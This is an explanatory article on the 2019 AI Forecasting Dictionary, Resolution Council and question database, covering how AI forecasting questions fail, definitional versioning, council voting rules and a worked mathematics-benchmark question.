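# The AI Forecasting Dictionary and Resolution Council of 2019

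## Why AI forecasting questions were hard to write, and who set out to fix it

In 2019, Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber published three tools for forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) under the name Parallel Forecast: the AI Forecasting Dictionary, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council and a database of 76 questions. The Dictionary defines technical terms so that many questions can use the same definitions. The Council was a panel of AI researchers who volunteered to judge outcomes that no written rule could settle, and the database provided ready-made questions for anyone running a forecasting project. All three were meant to help turn uncertainties about AI into questions that were precise enough to check later but still captured what people wanted to know.

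### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting platform is a website where people make numerical predictions about future events and later learn how well they did. On Metaculus, one such site, an author writes each question and its resolution criteria, the rules for which outcomes count as which answer. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call these criteria the "backbone" of a question because they set how and when it will resolve. Forecasters then enter probabilities, or a spread of values if the question asks for a quantity, and the site combines them into a community forecast. Once the facts are known, someone compares them with the criteria and declares the official outcome, called the resolution, which is used to score the forecasts.

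For example, Tamay (2019) asked on Metaculus how many AI papers would appear on the preprint server arXiv during 2019. The question was open from 12 August to 31 October 2019, and 42 people took part. The community forecast was 27,400 and the result was 27,050, an error of just over 1 per cent. Although resolving the question required only a count, it was not resolved until March 2021, fourteen months after the year ended.

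Forecasting platforms try to choose scoring rules that reward honesty. A common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. Someone who says 80 per cent gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p can expect a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The rule works only if everyone can tell what the outcome was.

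Turning a vague uncertainty into a question with a checkable answer is called operationalisation, and Lagerros and Goldhaber considered it an unsolved problem. One of their examples is "Will there be a slow take-off?", which means whether advanced AI will transform the world gradually or in a sudden leap. The question is important but too vague, because nobody could say what evidence would settle it, or on what date.

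A more concrete version of the question is whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Forecasters could settle that with economic statistics. But doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent, while world output has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year in recent decades. The answer may be a long way off, and Lagerros and Goldhaber were unsure that standard forecasting practice would help with a question that distant.

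In their last example, they brought the date closer by asking whether, by the end of 2020, there would be a program that played the strategy game StarCraft II at least as well as DeepMind's AlphaStar, using less than $10,000 of publicly available computing power. Forecasters could work on that question and soon find out whether they were right, but by the pair's own account it bore only tangentially on the uncertainty that had prompted the exercise. The question about world output is both important and precise, but forecasters would have to wait longer for the answer, so the trade-off is not simply between importance and precision.

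### Six ways a question fails

Gil observed in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021) that the wording of a question can largely determine how much anyone learns from the forecasts on it. Lagerros and Goldhaber had already identified six kinds of recurring faults in their own and other people's questions. Parallel's *Best practices for question writing* describes them with examples.

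Ambiguity is the most familiar problem. Terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or "hardcoded knowledge" have several meanings, so two forecasters can expect the same future and still give different numbers. A question is underspecified when its resolution criteria don't cover an outcome that could well occur. For example, a question might resolve positively if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. The criteria don't cover an article that finds the software better in human-resources meetings but worse in most other settings.

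A spurious resolution satisfies the wording of a question but not its purpose. The pair's example was "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?", which is presumably about governments taking control of advanced AI. If the United States government nationalised a carmaker (General Motors in one version of the example, Ford in another) for reasons to do with the car industry, the question could resolve positively because the company has a research division for self-driving cars. Forecasters who had thought hard about AI policy would then lose points. The pair also adapted a real question with a similar flaw from the Good Judgment Project, a large research project on forecasting. The question asked about a fatal incident in the contested waters of the South China Sea, and a battleship that accidentally ran over a fishing boat would have counted.

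Trivial pathways are harder to spot, because the outcome can be exactly the one the author had in mind but happen for an uninteresting reason. Lagerros and Goldhaber considered the question of when a program with no hardcoded knowledge would reach superhuman skill at Angry Birds, a game in which the player launches birds at structures to knock them down. The interesting difficulty is simulating the physics. But few people seemed to care about the annual competition for such programs, and performance had declined over the years. The date therefore depended almost entirely on whether a competent, funded team tried, so forecasting it would reveal little about how well AI could simulate physics.

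In a research agenda on AI governance that the pair drew on, Allan Dafoe had formally stated what a good question needs. Let E be the important event and Y the outcome that the question is about. For a good indicator, P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) are both close to 1. The carmaker example breaks the second condition, since the indicator can come true without the event. Angry Birds breaks the first, since the underlying capability could arrive and the indicator could still be false because nobody had built the program.

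Poorly chosen numbers can spoil a question, a problem Lagerros and Goldhaber called failed parameter tuning. They imagined asking when machines could do 100 per cent of jobs about as well as the median employee, at less than 10,000 times the cost. The answer might be far from the answer for 99.999 per cent, because a few odd occupations, such as underwater basket weaving, could be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. A threshold can also be so extreme that nobody disagrees. Everyone would have said that yearly world investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion, whereas a figure somewhere between $30 billion and $1 trillion might have divided opinion.

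The sixth fault is that some questions give forecasters an incentive to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a platform asks whether the world will end in 2024. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and submits p will face a penalty only if the world survives, so the expected penalty under the Brier score is (1 − q)p². The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but here the expected penalty is smallest at the lowest p the site accepts, often 1 per cent, whatever the forecaster believes.

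Better forecasters would not fix these faults. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* recounts the Good Judgment Project's finding that accuracy in geopolitics came from selecting the best performers, training them and putting them in teams. But when a question has a trivial pathway, skill can even make the problem worse, because a shrewder forecaster notices sooner that only one team's plans matter, and their forecast then reveals less about the technology.

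### The argument from scale

Lagerros and Goldhaber reported that a single question might take many hours to word carefully and test, and that forecasting projects kept repeating this work without systematically recording what they had learned. This was manageable for a project with a few dozen questions, but they believed that forecasting AI might require answers to a great many.

AI forecasting questions were hard to write partly because broad questions branch quickly. A researcher studying AI progress through its inputs might divide them into hardware, software and data. Studying hardware then means looking at its economics and at how far algorithms can run in parallel. The economics involves supply and demand, each of which interacts with regulation and innovation. This branch alone involves thousands of actors and hundreds of possible measures.

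They also roughly estimated how many uncertainties there were to forecast. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had about 140 articles in its archive. If those were a tenth of what the group needed to fulfil its mission, it would need 1,400 articles. With 1 to 30 uncertain claims in each, there would be 1,400 to 42,000 uncertainties to forecast. They compared this with the roughly 500 questions that the Good Judgment Project's forecasters answered in four years. The project competed in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, treats the project's results as important evidence on how to predict accurately.

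The estimate depends mostly on two guesses, the tenth and the range of 1 to 30, which Lagerros and Goldhaber presented as suppositions. The 140 articles and the 500 questions are approximate counts. At the Good Judgment Project's pace of about 125 questions a year, 1,400 questions would take 11 years and 42,000 would take more than three centuries. If the existing articles were half of what AI Impacts needed, rather than a tenth, the range would fall to between 280 and 8,400, and the lower end would be less than the project had already managed. Each uncertainty allows several operationalisations, which raises the total, but a sensible researcher would drop the less important ones, which lowers it. Lagerros and Goldhaber acknowledged both points and said only that there was a plausible case for scale.

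Lagerros and Goldhaber found some support in SciCast, a prediction tournament on science and technology that ran from 2013 to 2015. Its organisers had also concluded that they needed to produce questions in bulk, with templates and a style guide. They had run into the problem themselves, so their conclusion is arguably better evidence than the estimate. Lagerros and Goldhaber concluded that AI forecasting needed economies of scale, with work on earlier questions reused so that each additional one took little effort to write and answer.

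Seven years later, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) still described writing forecasting questions as laborious. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, they present a system that generates and resolves questions automatically. They built it for a different reason, which was to get many varied, difficult questions for developing and testing AI forecasters.

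### The people, the platform and the money

Lagerros and Goldhaber had met these problems while running their own AI forecasting platform. On 30 January 2019, Lagerros announced in *Inviting EA forecasters to AI forecasting platform* that the platform was live and looking for test users. The invitation was for members of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. It sought those who had a strong forecasting record or had thought quantitatively about AI progress. The platform was meant to support decisions at organisations working on AI safety and policy. Its users already included researchers from OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, as well as superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for its top 2 per cent of forecasters. The organisers held biweekly online workshops and gave biweekly prizes of $400 and $200 to the best commenters.

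This was Metaculus AI, a separate instance of Metaculus for questions about AI. According to the site's page *What are some suggestions for questions to launch*, users could be brief and "hand-wavy" as long as they explained why a question mattered to them. The team would then help with the operationalising, background data and resolution criteria, and would write a cluster of related questions where a single one could not capture an idea. The team said that it had no real limit on how many questions it could add. But a small staff had to do much of the work of making the questions precise, which helps to explain why the pair wanted definitions they could reuse.

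Several organisations funded the project. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund, quotes an application by "Jacob L." in its *April 2019* (2019) grant report. According to the application, Lagerros had earlier received a half-time salary from EA Grants, a programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports work on threats to human survival, had paid direct project expenses. Lagerros then left a master's programme to work on the project full-time and ran into logistical difficulties with other grantmakers. The application requested money for food, board, travel and some financial runway over about twelve months. The fund granted $27,000, with a payout date of 21 March 2019.

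The application described a private platform that would give AI safety and policy researchers direct access to forecasters of roughly superforecaster standard. The plan, as the fund quoted it, was about supplying good forecasters, not shared definitions or expert judges. The grant is only weak evidence of the project's quality. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended it, thought the work useful and knew Lagerros's earlier essays and organising, but wrote that he "did not assess the grant in detail". He relied on BERI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which had already looked into the project more closely. He wrote that his reasons for backing the idea itself were much the same as for two other forecasting grants in that round, $70,000 each to Metaculus and to the developer Ozzie Gooen. Habryka's biggest concern about Gooen's project was that people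 might never use the product.

On the Dictionary's website, Lagerros and Goldhaber, writing as Parallel, LLC, name only BERI as the funder. Lagerros's forum profile, under the username jacobjacob, credits both BERI and the Long-Term Future Fund. Both statements can be true if BERI funded the project and the Long-Term Future Fund covered Lagerros's living costs, as the application indicates.

The three tools appeared one at a time, each with a post on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI. The LessWrong post on the Dictionary is dated 8 August 2019 on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors both forums. The EA Forum post on the Council is from the same month, and the question database came third.

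## The AI Forecasting Dictionary

Lagerros and Goldhaber wanted the hard part of writing a question, settling what its terms mean, to be done only once. Their StarCraft question, for example, allowed $10,000 of computing power. A question writer has to decide whether that sum covers only the final training run or also the earlier experiments. The first author to settle such a point could publish the answer in the Dictionary, and later authors could adopt it by adding a short tag to their questions.

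Forecasters would also save time, because they would not have to relearn a definition for each question that used it. Both savings depend on reuse. If a definition takes ten hours to write and test, that is ten hours of work per question when one question uses it and half an hour when twenty do. Lagerros and Goldhaber therefore hoped that the Dictionary would become a Schelling point, a game theory term for a place where people expect to find each other without having arranged it. Question writers would know where to record their solutions to awkward cases and where to find other people's. The pair compared this to English common law, in which definitions develop as judges decide one case after another.

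Lagerros and Goldhaber released the Dictionary under the MIT licence, which lets any project use it freely. David Manheim was developing it further.

### What an entry contains

Parallel's *Dictionary v0.3.0*, the latest release, lists 24 entries, which fall roughly into six groups.

| Subject | Entries |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Credible media report; Credible technical announcement |
| Computing power and training | Compute (operational, training, architecture search, hyperparameter search, total needed: five entries); Years of experience used by an algorithm |
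| Work | Automatable; Full automation; Human task; Job |
| Advanced AI | Comprehensive AI service; Foom; High-level machine intelligence; Human-machine intelligence parity; Intelligence explosion |
| Techniques and systems | Adversarial example; Deep learning; Module; Self-driving car; System |
| Organisations and research | Single actor; AI safety research |

The compute entries address the StarCraft difficulty. "Training" compute covers training one particular architecture, while "total needed" adds the computing spent on choosing the architecture and tuning its settings. An author could pick whichever they meant, but would still have to convert between units, because Parallel measured both in petaflop/s-days (a quadrillion operations a second, kept up for a day) and the question sets its limit in dollars.

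The template in Parallel's *Guidelines* has a definition followed by examples and non-examples that clarify what the term covers. For example, a "credible media report" is an article in which a widely trusted outlet attests that something happened. CNN's report that the Go program AlphaGo had won four of five games against Lee Sedol qualifies, but a company's blog post or an article that only relays a researcher's claim does not. Parallel marked some cases as unclear or disputed. Under "deep learning", neural networks with hundreds of layers are definite examples and single-layer networks are non-examples, but networks with five or ten layers are disputed. Question writers can use these labels to see which outcomes need their own rule.

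An entry may also point to related entries and to forecasting questions that have used it. Links should lead to copies in the Internet Archive, so that they keep working and show what forecasters could have read at the time. In v0.3.0, however, no entry names a question that used it, and Parallel printed live web addresses rather than archived ones. The example lists under "high-level machine intelligence" are empty, although the *Guidelines* discourage empty lists because they can make resolution harder.

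### What "automatable" measures

The dictionary defines a job as "automatable" once a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee, with six months of training or less, at no more than 10,000 times the median employee's cost. The numbers come from Muehlhauser's *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Parallel's wording is somewhat ambiguous about who gets the training, but in Muehlhauser's version it is the machine.

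If the median employee costs $50,000 a year, a job still counts as automatable when the machine costs up to 10,000 times as much, or $500 million a year. Hardly any employer would pay that to replace one worker, so the threshold measures whether a machine can do the job at all, almost regardless of cost.

The definition of "automatable" does not cover when automation would become affordable. A machine that only just met the definition would have to become 10,000 times cheaper to match the cost of the employee. That would take about 13 years if the machine's cost halved every year, and nearly 27 if it halved every two years. The definition also leaves out whether the law would allow the machine, whether customers would accept it and how many people would lose their jobs. A forecast of when a job will become automatable is therefore a poor guide to unemployment, though it may be a good guide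 to technical progress.

Parallel counted a job as automatable only if a machine could replace every aspect of it. Self-driving trucks that could not load or unload would make most freight-trucking jobs automatable, but not home movers' jobs. As of 2019, lift operators counted as automatable, while ambulance drivers and epidemiologists did not.

### Versions, tags and the "^" mark

Definitions improve as people find faults in them, but forecasters have to know exactly what they are forecasting. Suppose someone in 2019 gives a 70 per cent probability that an epidemiologist's job will be automatable by 2030, partly because the cost allowance is generous. A later release of the Dictionary cuts the allowance from 10,000 times the employee's cost to no more than that cost. In 2030 a machine can do the job for 100 times what an epidemiologist costs. Under the original definition the answer is yes,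 and the forecaster's Brier penalty is 0.09. Under the new one the answer is no and the penalty is 0.49, although the forecaster was right about the technology.

Parallel's solution was to adopt Semantic Versioning, a standard from software, where a program can stop working if a component it relies on changes. Each release has a number of the form X.Y.Z. Programmers raise X for a change that breaks compatibility, Y for a compatible addition and Z for a small fix. In the Dictionary, cutting the cost allowance would presumably raise X, adding an entry would raise Y and correcting a misprint would raise Z.

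To use the Dictionary's terms, a question's author would add the tag [ai-dict-vX.Y.Z] to the end of the question, replacing X.Y.Z with the release number, or attach a longer notice to the same effect. Parallel kept old releases on the code-sharing site GitHub, where whoever resolved the question could look up the right one. New questions could therefore use an improved definition while old questions kept the one their forecasters had read.

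Authors could also write [ai-dict] with no number, which meant the latest stable release. They then risked a term changing after people had made their forecasts, as in the epidemiologist example. In 2019 there was also no stable release for the shorter tag to refer to, since Parallel described v0.3.0 as "not yet stable" and was still preparing version 1.0.

Authors who wanted to give a term their own meaning were supposed to mark it with "^", which Parallel allowed only on terms that had a Dictionary entry of the same name. The mark meant that readers shouldn't rely on the Dictionary's definition, but the author still had to supply another. One of Parallel's sample forecasts is that unsupervised language models will be "human-level^" by 2024, but it doesn't include a definition. "Human-level" also has no entry in v0.3.0, so the sample, which is tagged for version 1.3, would have been correct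 only if a later release had added one.

A version number fixes the Dictionary's own text but not the sources it relies on. Parallel defined a "job" as an occupation listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and warned that the official classification changes, so a question should also state which edition it means. Its example was "Research and Development in Nanotechnology", which became a separate category between 2012 and 2017, but this is a category of industry rather than an occupation, so the entry itself needed some correction. Web pages change too. Muehlhauser revised the page that the "automatable" numbers came from three times in 2016, and Open Philanthropy has since changed its name and moved the page to a new address. Archived links would have protected the Dictionary against both kinds of change.

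### Large terms and free variables

Some of the terms that forecasters most wanted to use were the hardest to define. Parallel's *Open Problems* lists four ways of dealing with "AGI":

- number the competing definitions AGI.d1, AGI.d2, AGI.d3 and so on;
- choose a single definition;
- drop the term in favour of a larger set of narrower ones, such as "high-level machine intelligence" and "superintelligence";
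- arrange terms in a tree, as programmers do with classes of objects, so that each specific term inherits the features of a more general one.

A single definition would be the easiest to use, but it would leave out much of what people mean by the word. Numbered definitions would separate the meanings, although few readers would remember which was which. A tree would show how the meanings were related, but only if they shared a core meaning that everyone could state.

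Version 0.3.0 came closest to dropping the term "AGI". It has no entry for AGI, but it has two narrower entries that measure different things. "Human-machine intelligence parity", taken from a 2016 Metaculus question, requires a machine to outscore at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam set by experts. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) requires a system that can automate at least 95 per cent of jobs, from a list that includes electricians and foresters. A machine could plausibly pass the exam long before it could do an electrician's work. Parallel still defined AI safety research as work to ensure that future AGI is safe, and the entry on comprehensive AI services refers to AGI "as defined above", although no definition appears above it.

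The narrower terms also have competing definitions. In *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that cost $500 million a year to replace one employee could count towards HLMI under the Dictionary's definition, but not under this one. Definitions continued to multiply after 2019. According to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), Misha Yagudin knew of at least five operationalisations of "human-level AGI". The same article concludes that forecasting works best with clear definitions, and that AI is a rather poor subject for it because such definitions take so much work to produce.

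HLMI also has what Parallel called free variables, numbers that authors could reasonably set differently. Parallel considered fixing them for everyone or letting authors treat the term as a function, HLMI(percentage, months, cost multiple). The usual definition would be HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), meaning 95 per cent of occupations, six months of training and 10,000 times the employee's cost. Version 0.3.0 fixes the numbers. The 95 per cent is in the HLMI entry and the other two come from the entry for "automatable", so changing that entry would also change the meaning of HLMI.

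Muehlhauser had already given a reason to let the numbers vary. He suggested that someone interested in the job market might ask about 70 per cent of occupations, with twelve months of training, at human cost. In Parallel's notation that is HLMI(0.70, 12, 1). He proposed that someone worried about losing control of AI look only at selected occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require the machine to match a worker at the 90th percentile of skill after one month's training, at any cost. Parallel's function can't express that version because it has no parameters for the choice of occupations or the level of skill.

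Functions would also have made some forecasts easy to check against each other. Any system that satisfies HLMI(0.95, 6, 1) also satisfies HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), since only the cost limit is looser. A forecaster who gives HLMI(0.95, 6, 1) the higher probability for the same date has made a mistake. This check doesn't work for HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000) and HLMI(0.70, 12, 1), because the first requires more occupations and the second a much lower cost. Functions also make questions easier to write but no easier to answer. Three settings for each of the three numbers would produce 27 questions for the same group of forecasters.

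Parallel's last open problem was how to store the definitions. The Dictionary was a single text file, which would be hard to search or link as it grew. In v0.3.0, a definition of progress in AI already appeared at the end of the entry for "module" and was missing from the list of contents.

### Whether AI researchers had to agree

Lagerros and Goldhaber wanted a standard for forecasting, not a consensus on what terms mean. AI researchers could object that they had never accepted the definitions, and that the field would learn little from forecasts based on them. Lagerros and Goldhaber replied that a definition only had to match some natural category of things to be suitable for forecasting, even if it was not the "one true definition". Their intended users were forecasters, who overlap only partly with AI researchers. Where groups used a term differently, the Dictionary could include a note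 saying so, and authors could then choose a meaning or avoid the word.

The reply works for scoring. Forecasters can compete fairly on whether a job will be "automatable" even if they all think 10,000 is a bad number to use, as long as they know it beforehand.

The reply is weaker for terms that already have a technical meaning. Another of Parallel's sample forecasts is that image classification will be robust against "unrestricted adversarial examples" by 2023. In v0.3.0, an adversarial example is an input with a change that people can't notice but that causes a system to misclassify it. Researchers use "unrestricted" for attacks that need not be subtle. A forecaster who knew the research would expect a far harder test than one who had read only the entry, and neither could tell from the tag which test was intended. A definition that matched researchers' usage would have made the question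 clearer to the forecasters themselves.

Staff at an AI safety or policy organisation might also misunderstand a forecast of "HLMI by 2029" if they didn't look up how much the machine was allowed to cost. Muehlhauser had met the same lack of clarity in earlier predictions, and could not tell how to combine experts' answers because they rarely said precisely what they were forecasting. Forecasters could have solved this among themselves by adopting the Dictionary, but comparing their forecasts with surveys of AI researchers would have required the surveys to use the same definitions.

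## The Resolution Council and the question database

Some questions about AI still need a judgement even when every term in them is defined. Lagerros and Goldhaber set up the Council for these cases and offered its services to any forecasting project. They launched it in beta to get early feedback on whether it was useful.

### Questions that needed a judge

Written criteria work badly for counterfactual questions, which concern what someone could have built, whether or not anybody did. Lagerros and Goldhaber imagined a forecaster in 2000 predicting that by 2020 a program would play Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. The forecaster was very plausibly right about the technology, since the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero should work for Othello. But Lagerros and Goldhaber believed that nobody had bothered to build a powerful Othello program this way,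 so on a strict reading the prediction failed. As with Angry Birds, a good forecaster would have thought mostly about who would take up the project.

They changed the question to whether it would seem more than 95 per cent certain that someone who tried could create such a program, given the technology of 2020 and a fixed limit on resources. Experts can answer that even if nobody tries. The new wording removes the trivial pathway, but the high threshold biases resolutions towards "no". Suppose experts consider ten unbuilt programs and think each 90 per cent likely to work. If their confidence is well judged, about nine would work, yet all ten questions would resolve negatively. Forecasters would have to allow for this bias.

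Similarity questions arise when researchers move from one test to another. For example, OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2. If researchers later trained systems on a new version of the game, someone would have to judge whether the results were comparable. Without a judge, forecasters would have to guess which test researchers would favour. Lagerros and Goldhaber thought people should ask about researchers' preferences separately.

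The Council would also settle borderline cases of terms such as "hard-coded domain knowledge", a task that overlapped with the Dictionary's work. One example was reward shaping, in which programmers give a learning system extra rewards for intermediate steps. With enough of these rewards, the system is no longer learning "from first principles", but it is hard to set the limit in advance.

Valuation questions ask directly for an opinion. Lagerros and Goldhaber's example was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a research agenda for training advanced AI safely. A question writer who wanted to know how promising IDA would look in three years could write a long specification of experiments and their possible outcomes, or could name an evaluator and ask how plausible IDA would seem to that person then.

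### Membership, procedure and cost

According to the form for prospective members, the council would have at least five people at first and possibly twenty or more later. Members needed a technical background in AI, at least at the level of a PhD student, and some understanding of how a question's literal wording can differ from its intended meaning. Parallel wanted them to come from a range of organisations and technical fields. The first round would last about a year, and members would meet roughly every quarter, once for each batch of questions.

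A forecasting project first filled in a request form for the AI Forecasting Resolution Council. It wrote the request in the exact words the members would see, and its forecasters had to know that wording. Parallel promised to say within a week whether the Council could take the request. Before the meeting, Parallel might do further research and prepare a briefing. The members, who had signed a public pledge to answer as well as they could on a set date, would then attend and vote. Parallel had no vote, but it chose which requests went forward and what background the members read.

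The verdicts would go into the Dictionary to guide later cases, as court decisions do in the common law that Lagerros and Goldhaber admired. But members did not have to justify their votes, which would have made the verdicts weak precedents. If the Council ruled that a Dota system had not learned from first principles, a later author could not tell whether the reason was the reward shaping or some other help. Projects could also keep their requests private, and those requests would not appear on the public site.

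Parallel estimated that, for each batch of questions, a council member would spend one hour on an initial evaluation, two hours on settling the questions and two to six hours on overheads. That makes 5 to 9 hours per member, or 25 to 45 hours for a council of five. Four batches a year would take the council 100 to 180 hours. Members would receive only a symbolic honorarium, and Parallel had not yet decided the amount.

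If each question took ten minutes, the council could settle 12 in the two hours set aside for each batch, or 48 a year, and each verdict would take about two to four hours of researchers' time in total. Lagerros and Goldhaber's lowest estimate of the number of uncertainties worth forecasting was 1,400. If one in ten of those needed a verdict, a single panel would take about three years to decide them. A larger council could work faster by splitting into panels, and the pair set no limit on its size because they could pick the voters for each verdict at random.

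### Majority vote and May's theorem

For yes-or-no questions the Council would use majority vote, which the membership form described as the only fair rule when the answer has to be yes or no. The claim resembles a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952, an early example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls a characterisation theorem: a proof that only one method satisfies a given set of conditions. May's theorem applies to choices between two options and has three main conditions:

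- Anonymity: if members exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every member reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie or a yes and a member then moves towards yes, the result is a yes. The same holds for no.

When all five members vote, only majority rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Anonymity means that only the number of yes votes matters. If three yes votes against two produced a no, neutrality would require two yes votes against three to produce a yes. One member switching from no to yes would then change the result from yes to no, which positive responsiveness forbids. Three yes votes must therefore produce a yes, and so must four or five.

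With six members, no fixed rule can satisfy both anonymity and neutrality and always give an answer. If the vote is three to three and every member switches sides, it is still three to three, so the result must stay the same under anonymity but reverse under neutrality. The Council would have needed a tie-break, such as a casting vote for the chair, which violates anonymity, or a default of "no", which violates neutrality. The form set a minimum of five members but did not require an odd number.

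*A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) calls May's conditions compelling when people choose between two options. Neutrality is less obviously right for the Council, because a wrong yes and a wrong no may not be equally bad. An author who wants a question to resolve positively only on strong evidence could reasonably require four votes out of five, which would treat the members equally but not the two answers.

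May's theorem also doesn't address whether the group is likely to be right, which matters more to forecasters than whether each member had equal influence. The jury theorem of the eighteenth-century philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet is a better argument for majority vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it assumes that jurors have equal and independent chances of being right, better than a coin toss. If each of five members is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is then right about 84 per cent of the time. The Council's members would have read the same briefing and met before voting, so their mistakes would probably not have been independent. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single member.

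### When three members are sure and two are not

Majority voting is a problem for questions that contain a probability, because the result can conflict with the average of the members' estimates. Suppose the Council has to decide whether it is at least 95 per cent likely that a lab could build some system, and its five members privately put the chance at 97, 96, 96, 80 and 60 per cent. Three of them vote yes, so the official answer is that the system is "95% likely", although the average estimate is 85.8 per cent. Conversely, with estimates of 99, 99, 94, 94 and 94 per cent, the majority votes no although the average is 96.

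This happens because a majority vote on a threshold depends only on whether the median (middle) estimate reaches it. In the example the median is 96 per cent, and it would still be 96 if the most doubtful member had said 5 per cent instead of 60. That member may have noticed an obstacle that the others missed, in which case the vote ignores the most useful information the members have.

Averaging would use that information, but it would also let members manipulate the result. Suppose four members estimate 97, 96, 96 and 96 per cent and the fifth believes 92. The average is 95.4 per cent, which passes. If the fifth member wants the claim to fail, they can report 80 instead and bring the average down to 93. Exaggerating achieves nothing under majority vote, because 92 and 80 both count as one no vote. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin prove more generally that wherever any voting rule can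 resist strategic voting and meet five other conditions, majority rule is the only one that does.

A council could avoid the threshold by publishing its median estimate as a number, which would limit the effect of exaggerated estimates and show how close the decision was. *Long list of AI questions*, a later collection, similarly asks a "resolution council" for its best estimate. A number would suit a question about a quantity, but for a yes-or-no question, the estimate would still have to be converted to a yes or a no before the platform could score it.

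### Forecasting the judges instead of the event

If a panel decides the outcome, forecasters may do better by studying the panel than by studying AI. Lagerros and Goldhaber recognised this problem with valuation questions. They wanted evaluators whose opinions were generally harder and more laborious to forecast than the underlying event. They also wanted to trust that the evaluation tracked something important that was hard to define directly.

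How much the judges matter depends on their accuracy. Let E be the event and V a verdict that it happened. The forecaster is scored on V, whose probability is

P(V) = P(V | E) × P(E) + P(V | not E) × (1 − P(E)).

If the judges are right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the event happens, this comes to 0.05 + 0.9 × P(E). A forecaster who learns something that raises P(E) by 10 percentage points should then raise their forecast by 9. If the judges are right only 60 per cent of the time, the formula becomes 0.4 + 0.2 × P(E), and the same discovery should raise the forecast by only 2 points. In that case, learning which way the judges lean could improve the forecast more than weeks of research on the technology.

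The pair's condition is easiest to meet when the judges have facts to find, as in a comparison between two versions of Dota. It is much harder to meet for the question about IDA, where the answer depends only on what the evaluator will think, and an evaluator who has written about IDA may be quite easy to predict. Making the Council's membership public, as Parallel intended, would have made evaluators even easier to predict. Drawing five voters at random from a pool of twenty would have helped by making it less useful to study any one member, since each would have only a one-in-four chance of voting on a given question. But random selection would not have helped if all twenty shared the same prejudices.

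### The database and its robustness ratings

To give question writers good questions to start from, Lagerros and Goldhaber also released 76 of them under the MIT licence, with detailed resolution criteria, categories and spreadsheets of relevant data and outside views. The collection grew out of their work on Metaculus AI, where several of the questions already had forecasts and discussion. Others came from a question set published by BERI or from the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on AI, and the pair often spent a lot of time improving the criteria.

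They had refined many of the criteria through exchanges with forecasters. The agenda for one workshop gave participants three minutes to list uncertainties about resolution and five minutes to discuss them before writing down any estimates. The questions were about growth in the computing power used to train AI, including whether it would fall short of 8-fold or of 32-fold over some two-year interval. Growing 8-fold in two years means doubling every eight months, and growing 32-fold means doubling about every five.

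A column headed "Robustness" gave the pair's overall estimate of how well each question avoided the six failure modes. This would have helped a project choose questions quickly, but a single rating can't show which faults a question has. A question might be well protected against trivial pathways and still be ambiguous. The pair also rated questions that they had written themselves.

### Seventy per cent on a mathematics exam

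One question with a "high" rating asked whether a neural model would reach at least 70 per cent on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. A neural model is a program that learns from examples through layers of simple connected units. Lagerros and Goldhaber gave the question three routes to "yes":

1. a credible report of a neural model scoring at least 70 per cent on the "task suite" used in a 2019 DeepMind paper;
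2. a judgement by a council of experts that such a model was 95 per cent likely to be possible if a sufficiently competent lab tried;
3. a judgement by a council of experts, with 95 per cent confidence, that a neural model's performance on another benchmark was equally impressive.

The expert routes deal with two of the problems the Council was meant to solve. Route 2 covers the case where nobody tries, and route 3 the case where researchers switch to another test. Both still depend on what 70 per cent on the "task suite" means.

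The DeepMind paper is almost certainly *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019). Its "task suite" is a set of computer-generated problems in areas such as algebra, arithmetic and probability, not a school exam. The interpolation tests contain the same types of problem as the training data, while the extrapolation tests go beyond it, for example with larger numbers or longer chains of steps. An answer counts only if every character is correct, and the overall score is the average across problem types.

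Their best model, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models), scored 76 per cent on interpolation and 50 per cent on extrapolation. If "task suite" meant the interpolation tests, a model had already passed the 70 per cent mark in the paper the question was based on. *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) then raised both scores with a modified Transformer.

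| Reading of "task suite" | Saxton and colleagues | Schlag and colleagues | At least 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation tests | 76% | 81.9% | Yes, both |
| Extrapolation tests | 50% | 54.7% | No |
| Average of the two, weighted equally | 63% | 68.3% | No |

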